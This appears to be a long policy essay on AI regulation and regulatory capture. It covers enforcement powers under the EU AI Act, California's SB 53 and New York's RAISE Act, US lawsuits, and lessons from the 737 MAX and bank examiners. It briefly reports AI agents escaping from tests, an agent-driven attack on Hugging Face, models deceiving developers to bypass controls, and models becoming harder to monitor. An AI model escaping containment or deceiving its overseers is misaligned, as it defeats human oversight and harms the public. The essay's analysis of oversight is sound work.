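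After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, its inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

These are large effects for something that takes an official a few hours. But both groups of employers had already been inspected and faced a fine, so Johnson measured what publicity adds to enforcement, not what it does alone. Local employers could also see that OSHA might visit them next, and he found signs that they worried about how their workers would react.

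AI developers depend heavily on their staff, and an engineer who is ashamed of her employer can usually find another job. But pressure from staff doesn't always favour the overseer. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed. The companies are also in the news every day, so one more critical statement about OpenAI would add less to what people know than a press release about an obscure factory. Publicity would probably work best when an overseer revealed something specific that rivals and customers could not have known, such as a failed safeguard test.

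### An investigator that cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It can demand documents and testimony. It publishes what it thinks caused the accident and recommends changes, but it can't force an airline or a regulator to make them. The Transportation Secretary must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department and give reasons for refusing any.

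The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, which is impressive for a body without enforcement powers. Its investigators are known for their competence, and a company that ignored them would look terrible after a second accident. The figure may slightly overstate the board's influence, because recommendations that cost little are easier to accept and investigators may avoid proposing changes that nobody will make.

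Expensive recommendations can go unimplemented for decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the US National Transportation Safety Board called for automatic systems to stop trains when drivers made mistakes. Congress did not require such a system until 2008, weeks after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

A similar board for AI could investigate incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and explain them to every developer. Engineers might speak to it more freely than to a prosecutor because it would not punish anyone. But it would be poorly suited to delaying a release by a month, because the developer could release the model and replace it with another before a recommendation became law. Some other body would need the power to act quickly on the board's findings.

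### Letting inspectors choose

Officials with strong powers still have to decide where to look. In an experiment related to their audit study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the Gujarat pollution regulator to double the rate of inspections at half of 960 plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and the plants that received them improved their compliance only slightly.

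The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own inspections did. When its officials chose which plants to visit, they had visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used a model of these choices to estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The experiment measured the effect of extra inspections directly, but the threefold difference depends on the model's assumptions.

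This supports giving AI supervisors discretion over what to inspect. They can visit all of the roughly five developers, but they must still choose which training run, safeguard or team to examine. Requiring them to check every document equally would waste much of their time. Random checks are still useful because a developer that can predict what inspectors will examine can hide problems elsewhere.

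Gujarat's officials could make good choices about which plants to inspect because they already knew a lot about them. Officials who know little about an AI developer have less to base their choices on. Discretion also makes favouritism easier to hide, because an inspector who avoids a friendly company can say that another looked more dangerous.

### The powers in four laws

The frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York grant different powers. The table shows these powers as of December 2026.

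| Law | What triggers action | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (powers in force since 2 August 2026) | Breach of the duties on general-purpose models; false or missing information; refusal of an evaluation or an ordered measure | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | They do not approve models beforehand, but can restrict, withdraw or recall them in the EU |
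| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Failure to publish safety documents or report incidents; misleading statements about catastrophic risk; breach of the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Failure to file required reports; false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |

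The AI Act gives the Commission something close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model, discuss remedies with the developer and make the resulting commitments binding. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release, although most of the Act's duties concern models placed on the EU market. The Commission may have little power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

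The Act reserves its highest fines for banned uses of AI. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $1.4 billion for breaking the ban, but at most $600 million for failing to control a model that could cause a catastrophe.

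If that developer releases its model with the safeguard unfinished, the Commission could argue that the developer failed to reduce a known risk. Officials would have to ask questions, wait for the answers and perhaps run tests, so the month would probably be over before they could order anything. They could still withdraw the model in Europe afterwards. The developer would keep its sales elsewhere, but other governments might ask why their own citizens could still use a model that was too dangerous for Europeans.

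California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, mostly requires large developers to disclose information. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules or its own framework.

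Enforcing a developer's framework makes its voluntary promises binding, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A developer that promises not to release a model until its safeguards pass their tests would break the law by releasing it early, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The same release may be legal if the developer promised only that managers would consider the test results.

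The definition of an incident is narrow as well. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured no one, so OpenAI's duty to report it might depend on a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to bypass its controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to make it tougher after the attack.

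New York's legislature originally passed a stronger RAISE Act, which banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and lowered the fines. At the present rates, a developer would have to pay the maximum fine for 68 violations before the total exceeded $200 million.

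Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside audits, which begin in 2028. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the law, a model doesn't have to pass an audit before release. The audits could reveal otherwise unnoticed breaches, but they won't deter much if the penalties are on the scale of New York's. Even a $10 million fine would be a twentieth of what the developer gains from its early release. The audits would matter more if customers, insurers or another state's attorney general could use the findings.

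### The EU's information requests

The EU AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests in late August. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, so these requests carry more weight than informal ones.

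On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

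*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, say they want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The fine for false answers won't deter developers if the AI Office can't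 tell when an answer is false.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft Commission rule under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would stop a developer from escaping a fine by dragging out the case. But a fine deters less if it is ten years away. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, a $600 million fine due in ten years is equivalent to about $230 million today. A developer would give up a $200 million gain to avoid that fine only if it thought the chance of having to pay was at least 86 per cent.

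### American subpoenas and lawsuits

American officials have relied mostly on laws that are much older than frontier AI. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use before a possible lawsuit. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

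The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as misleading customers about safety. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking it. That was about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue, yet Facebook's shares rose on the day newspapers reported the figure. An FTC order could bind OpenAI or Anthropic for years, but it would do little to punish the conduct that led to it.

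The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, has announced that all developers must report incidents immediately and fix the problems. Curi says the force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The force has no statute of its own, so a developer that ignored the instruction would probably have more to fear from the president's anger, or from the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the force, than from the force itself.

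California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

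OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state's two claims rest on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that endangers a community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000.

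Courts can count violations differently, however. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants. The penalty was just $1,250 per violation, but the company had made a very large number of misleading communications. OpenAI's statements about safety reached many people, so its potential penalty is hard to estimate. The injunction may matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its systems and test models securely, which SB 53 does not let officials order.

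At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbots have done to children and adults. These consumer protection cases have little to do with models escaping from tests, but they add to the company's legal costs and could show other states how courts count violations.

None of these actions has yet led to a fine, as far as public reports show. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and an early test came in September, when The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court would have to decide whether this was a violation. Even if the state proved it, the maximum penalty would be far smaller than what the developer in the invented case earns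 in a day.

### Weak law, small staff or reluctance?

Enforcement can fail because the law is too weak, because there are too few officials to catch violations, or because officials could act but don't want to. These failures can look alike from outside, since in each case a developer may release a risky model and not be fined. Legislators who misread the cause may spend money on inspectors when the law is too weak to deter anyone, even if the inspectors catch every breach.

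Under the deterrence formula, more enforcement staff can't make a developer comply if it would still profit from a violation when certain to pay the largest fine. SB 53's fines are too small by this test in the invented case, and the RAISE Act's will be too. Both laws' publication and reporting duties still give journalists and other officials useful information, but the penalties need to be many times larger or rise with turnover.

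Europe's problem is more likely to be too few staff than small fines. The AI Act's fines are large enough to deter breaches if the chance of paying them is high enough, but Virkkunen's office learned of some incidents from newspapers. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, including people who promote European AI and write guidance. More technical staff would raise the chance of detecting a breach. Requiring developers to keep better records would too, because an agency of any size will struggle to find incidents that the company hasn't noticed.

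Reluctance is harder to prove, because officials who hold back usually have a respectable reason. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend starting with questions. Suspicion would be more justified if the Commission found that a developer had given false answers and then did nothing for another year. Publishing the date of each request and whether the developer answered it fully would make such a delay easier to notice.

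California officials had a financial reason to be reluctant to sue OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway. Voters elect California's attorney general separately from the governor, which may have made this easier, and public anger about the Hugging Face attack must have helped.

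In the US, it is uncertain whether federal regulators have the legal power to make a developer comply, and whether they would use it. The FTC can't fine a company for a first offence, and the president can dismiss commissioners who investigate a company he favours. Hiring more inspectors would not solve either problem.

Legislators who want to stop the early release should first give officials the power to delay a model while a serious safety question is open. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act would allow this only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and an unfinished safeguard probably wouldn't meet that threshold. A shorter delay with a lower threshold would suit the invented case better. The developer would have to wait until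 the month was up, and would face a fine based on its turnover if it refused.

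## How do regulators come to serve the firms they regulate?

An official who can delay a model for a month may choose not to. She may doubt the evidence, have come to see the question as the developer does, or hope to work for the developer one day. Scholars call an overseer captured if it regularly serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. Politicians and commentators use the word more loosely, sometimes for any decision that a company likes.

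### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. A critic who alleges capture must first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could prove her wrong. She must then show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss compare evidence of motive alone to a murder inquiry in which a son quarrelled with his father days before the killing, which makes him a suspect but does not prove him guilty.

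Suppose an overseer lets a developer release its model with the safeguard unfinished. The fact that this pleases the developer proves very little. The officials may have thought that another month would add hardly any safety, lacked the legal power to insist on it, or made an honest mistake. A critic would have a better case if the overseer's technical staff had recommended waiting and their superiors, after pressure from the developer, had overruled them without a good reason. She would also need to show that policy was bent repeatedly, as the definition requires.

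Scholars have been too quick to accuse regulators of capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Economists came to call this a classic case of capture. But Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer review of the records found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

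The strict standard will miss some real cases, since a company that pressures an official by telephone may leave no record. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are more common. Their test is good for judging an accusation against a particular agency, but it would be a poor guide to designing a new agency, because a legislature that waited for proof of capture before taking precautions would act too late.

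Capture also comes in degrees. If a safety rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion, the public gains $6 billion. If companies weaken the rule so that it prevents only $7 billion of harm, the public still gains $3 billion and should keep it. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If companies weaken it so much that it prevents only $3 billion of harm, the public loses $1 billion a year and would do better to abolish or replace it. This is strong capture, which Carpenter and Moss suspect is rare, so evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair an agency rather than close it.

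### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The best-known explanation of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971), who treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that relatively small groups manage to obtain it because a few companies can gain a great deal from a rule, while its cost is spread over so many people that nobody has much reason to object.

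If a lenient rule gained five developers $200 million each and cost 330 million Americans the same $1 billion in total, each American would lose about $3. A developer could sensibly spend millions on lawyers to get the rule, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon reading it to save $3. The five companies can also agree to share the work, while members of the public would mostly wait for someone else to do it. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs after politics among the things a well-organised industry can offer.

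Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A later assessment in ProMarket praises his contribution but says he overclaimed. Industries have fought many safety and pollution rules and lost. Public indifference can also end quickly after a disaster, and the attack on Hugging Face made AI oversight much harder for politicians to ignore.

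The industries Stigler had in mind wanted regulation because it kept out competitors. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that heavy compliance costs could likewise protect large AI developers because only they could afford them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing this kind of capture by spreading fear about AI. But the FRONTIER Act would reserve its heaviest duties for the largest developers, so those duties would be unlikely to keep out small ones.

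Carpenter and Moss think that industries now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to acquire it. They call successful attempts corrosive capture, including when federal officials override stricter state rules. Other groups may want stricter regulation. Ball notes that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, universities and others, who would also have a stake in what a regulator does. A regulator that delayed a harmless model to protect lawyers' incomes would also be serving a special interest, even though it looked strict.

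### Tirole's supervisor

Stigler explained why an industry would want to influence a regulator. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled how a deal between them could work and what would prevent it. His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, which in AI oversight could be a legislature, an oversight body and a developer.

The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent would like to keep from the principal. She can hide the evidence but can't forge it. If she reports nothing, the principal doesn't know whether she found nothing or is keeping quiet, so she has silence to sell. The agent would pay any price up to what the report would cost it. The principal can prevent the deal by making honesty worth more to the supervisor than anything the agent can offer. If there is also some chance that a later check will expose her, she reports honestly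 when:

reward for reporting + (chance of exposure × penalty for hiding) > value of the agent's offer

Suppose an official earning $200,000 a year discovers that a developer's safeguard doesn't work, and the developer would gain $200 million from an early release. She knows that the company hires former officials at $1 million a year, so three years there would earn her an extra $2.4 million. If keeping quiet raised her chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, her silence would be worth $240,000 to her, even though the company had not bribed her or offered her a job.

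If she had no chance of being exposed, the government would have to pay her more than $240,000 for a single honest report. If a second team had a 20 per cent chance of finding the same fault, she would have a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million in pension and future earnings. That is an expected penalty of $200,000, so a reward of just over $40,000 would be enough. The developer, meanwhile, would pay $3 million in salary and get a useful employee and an extra month of sales worth 67 times that amount.

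The example exaggerates how carefully officials calculate, and most would report the fault because it is their job. But it shows why a modest bonus or a stern code of conduct may be too weak when a developer has so much at stake. Rewards also work less well for AI than in Tirole's model, where the supervisor can't invent evidence. An assessor paid for finding faults may exaggerate them. Raising the chance of exposure is safer, since it deters both false alarms and false assurances.

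### Depending on the firm's information

An overseer can also end up serving a developer without any deal between them. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and regulators' lack of information make an industry prone to capture, and that AI has all three. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

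The UK AI Security Institute had this difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) But the institute could not properly run its own tests of that version, so however sceptical its staff were, they had only the company's word for the result.

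Relying on firms for information weakens oversight, but it doesn't prove capture. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators have to get specialised information from the firms they regulate. These regulators can favour the industry even when they are trying to serve the public, and the result is sometimes still better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. An official who accepts a developer's evidence may therefore be making the best choice available to her, though she would be better placed to judge that evidence if she could repeat the test.

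### Jobs

Officials may go easy on a firm that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this among US patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. Favouritism is easier to study in patents because each examiner makes many similar decisions. An AI supervisor might make only a few important decisions a year, so favouritism would be much harder to detect.

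Officials can also improve their job prospects by being strict. A company facing tough rules will pay for someone who understands them, and an examiner who misses obvious faults looks less competent to employers. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that jobs are a reward for leniency. How the prospect of a later job affects officials probably depends on whether the employer can see what a particular official did for it.

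### A shared outlook

Officials may favour an industry because they have come to share its outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Regulators may adopt the views of people they identify with, consider more successful than themselves, or meet often. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, a bank examiner who admired the mathematicians on Wall Street could sincerely believe that their models made banks safer. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the industry had deliberately cultivated the outlook and the public had suffered from it.

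AI assessors come from an unusually narrow circle. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, and could end up as an intellectual "monoculture". This would not necessarily make assessors lenient, since many of them worry intensely about catastrophes, as do many of the researchers they assess. But they may be more likely to overlook a danger that neither group has thought about, or to neglect everyday harms such as a hiring system that rejects disabled applicants. Kalkar and colleagues make this argument, and they work for organisations that study AI in everyday use, so they have their own interest in a broader agenda.

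Good intentions don't remove this kind of bias. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where laboratories have had to develop precautions because an expert's expectations can affect what she notices in the evidence. An AI assessor who knows and respects the engineer who built a safeguard may stop testing it a little sooner, probably without realising that she is favouring the engineer.

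### Two examiners for the same bank

It is usually hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or just has better-behaved firms to regulate. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, addresses this problem by comparing how state and federal examiners rated the same bank. Many American banks have a state charter, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank could not choose a friendlier examiner for a bad year.

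Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge, which suggests that they had been presenting their accounts more favourably to state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis.

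Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in banking, and found no support for this. The states' leniency had more to do with the local economy, and to some extent with having fewer resources. A state official who downgraded a bank in a recession could expect it to lend less to local businesses. An official who avoided the downgrade might have been trying to protect her neighbours, but she still left them with a weaker bank.

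By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is good evidence of harmful leniency but not of capture, because the study does not show that the banks caused it. The distinction affects the remedy, since a ban on later jobs in banking would have done little to stop examiners from being lenient out of worry about local employment. Governments that host AI developers, such as California's, may have similar worries about investment and jobs.

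AI overseers could make a similar comparison. American and British institutes could test the same version of a model separately and record their conclusions before talking to each other. A persistent difference between their conclusions would be worth investigating. But the banking study had thousands of inspections, and with only a few models to test each year, a pattern would take a long time to appear.

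### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

Regulators can become dependent on a company by letting its employees carry out checks for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this. Boeing engineers who act as the FAA's authorised representatives approve parts of Boeing's designs. They are supposed to put the FAA's interests first in this work, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

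Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transport committee published the results of an 18-month investigation.

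They found that Boeing had kept important facts from the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function could lead to more scrutiny and more pilot training. One of the authorised representatives agreed with this approach.

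Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. In 2016 it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that the system had changed. By then the FAA had delegated most of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing. Boeing also had a strong reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed it.

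The FAA knew about some of the risks it accepted. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists and accepted Boeing's position on protecting the rudder cables from engine debris.

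The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest in safe planes is not hard to define, and documents show what Boeing wanted and did. It falls short because Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more, so Boeing did not have to persuade the agency by itself. Lobbying by manufacturers may have influenced Congress, but that would be capture of the legislature more than of the FAA.

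In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An aircraft has far more parts than officials could check, and Boeing's engineers know many of them better than anyone at the FAA. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in 2020, but it required the FAA to approve individual representatives, made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and banned them from interfering with representatives' work.

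AI overseers will have to delegate too, because developers run far more tests than any agency could repeat. The 737 MAX case suggests that a developer shouldn't decide alone which parts of its system are new or dangerous enough to need outside attention. An overseer could let the developer test routine changes but keep responsibility for testing any part that might cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to report any later change to those parts, and the overseer would then reconsider what it had delegated. For the unfinished safeguard, officials themselves would at least have to see the failed tests before anyone at the company classified them as minor.

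### Influence on AI policy

There is still little research on industry influence over AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Of these, 15 described companies influencing which issues policymakers discussed, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Another 9 described companies controlling information, and 7 said that policymakers deferred to companies because of their status. The experts worried most that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that focused on some goals at the expense of others.

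The study helps identify which methods to look for, but interviews with 17 people can't show how much any of them changed policy. It also describes a period before AI companies spent heavily on elections and before most current laws existed.

Companies have since spent much more. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025. Election money soon exceeded both companies' lobbying. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

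Developers are therefore partly spending against each other, unlike the united industry Stigler described. But the prospect of spending can influence a politician even if the money never reaches her opponent. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Other legislators would have noticed, including some who had never met anyone from the group.

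The RAISE Act is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's test. Technology companies lobbied hard against the original bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiations moved it towards what they wanted by dropping its ban on risky releases and lowering its fines. It is harder to show that the companies caused the change, because Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, and President Trump had just threatened to take states to court over their AI laws. People also disagree about whether the original ban would have served the public. The evidence justifies suspicion of capture but does not yet prove it.

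Kalkar and colleagues raise a similar concern about a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress in October 2026. The bill would have the government act only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They see such thresholds as part of an agenda that developers set. But California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already used nearly the same figures, so Anthropic may have copied legislators. Anthropic had supported SB 53, though, and an earlier draft or a record of meetings might show who first proposed the figures.

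People also move between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year and said he would give his pay to charity. These moves show that governments and developers recruit from a small pool of people, though not that anyone did a company a favour in office. A young official at either institute can easily see that she might later work for an AI company.

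### Cooling-off periods and rotation

Mehta proposes a cooling-off period before officials can join a developer. In the example of the official who finds a broken safeguard, keeping quiet was worth $240,000 to her because it raised her chance of a well-paid job. If a two-year wait halved that effect, keeping quiet would be worth $120,000, less than the $200,000 she could expect to lose from being found out. She would then report the fault even without a bonus.

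But the wait would make the agency less attractive to honest people. An engineer who could return to a developer at $1 million a year would give up $1.6 million by spending two more years on a $200,000 salary. An agency that already struggles to hire engineers might lose its best applicants. Under a narrower rule in American banking law, senior examiners must wait one year before working for a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for AI would let a departing official work for developers she had not recently supervised. It would still give her less reason to favour the company she supervises, and it would deter far fewer applicants.

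Former employees often also have shares in a developer. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that would stop evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares. The rule seems reasonable, though it may exclude many of the people who know the company best. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly, so the agency might have to hire a former employee months before she could assess that developer.

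Moving supervisors between developers would limit their friendships with company staff and make it harder for a company to reward a particular official. As with replacing an outside assessor, some knowledge of the company would be lost, so the agency should move people gradually. If a team of 20 replaced its five longest-serving members each year, 15 would always have at least a year's experience of the company, and no one would stay longer than four years. New members could also start by reviewing one of the team's old decisions, before they had made friends with anyone who worked on it.

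### Seats, experts and records

Nguyen and colleagues want an AI oversight body to reserve seats for public interest organisations and allied governments. These members would be more likely to ask about privacy or jobs, which developers and intelligence agencies might neglect. But a part-time member with no technical staff will often have to accept the experts' description of a test, and the experts may all come from the same professional circle. A few seats with money for independent advice would probably do more than many seats without it. Adding members with more interests to protect would also slow urgent decisions.

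In-house expertise reduces regulators' dependence on developers' information more directly, because an official who can repeat a test doesn't have to take the company's word for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the government pay for students' training in return for a period of service, as intelligence agencies do. They also want assessment to become a profession with stable careers, so that people don't treat it as a step toward a job at a developer. This would take years. In the meantime, developers could lend engineers, and Nguyen and colleagues propose that these engineers help build shared testing tools. That is safer than having them judge their own employer's model.

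Assessors' expertise also needs checking. Kalkar and colleagues propose hiding simulated cases among assessors' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. An overseer could plant a known fault in a test system and see whether the assessor found and reported it. If she missed it, she might need training or might have become too trusting. The test would not show which, but it would reveal the problem before she missed a fault in a real model. Building a convincing simulated case would take skilled staff away from examining real models.

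Overseers could also appoint someone to argue against the developer. Kwak suggests having devil's advocates inside agencies to challenge the prevailing view. In the 737 MAX case, such a person might have asked why planes with an unfinished fix were still flying. But colleagues may get used to the objections and stop listening, especially if the same person has to object to everything. Giving the job to a different official each time would help.

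Open records make several kinds of influence easier to detect. Mehta proposes that officials disclose private meetings with developers. An agency could also publish the drafts of a rule and the comments that led to each change, with security details removed. This would have helped settle who proposed the thresholds in the AI bills. But disclosure may make officials and engineers speak less frankly, and lobbyists may switch to unrecorded conversations.

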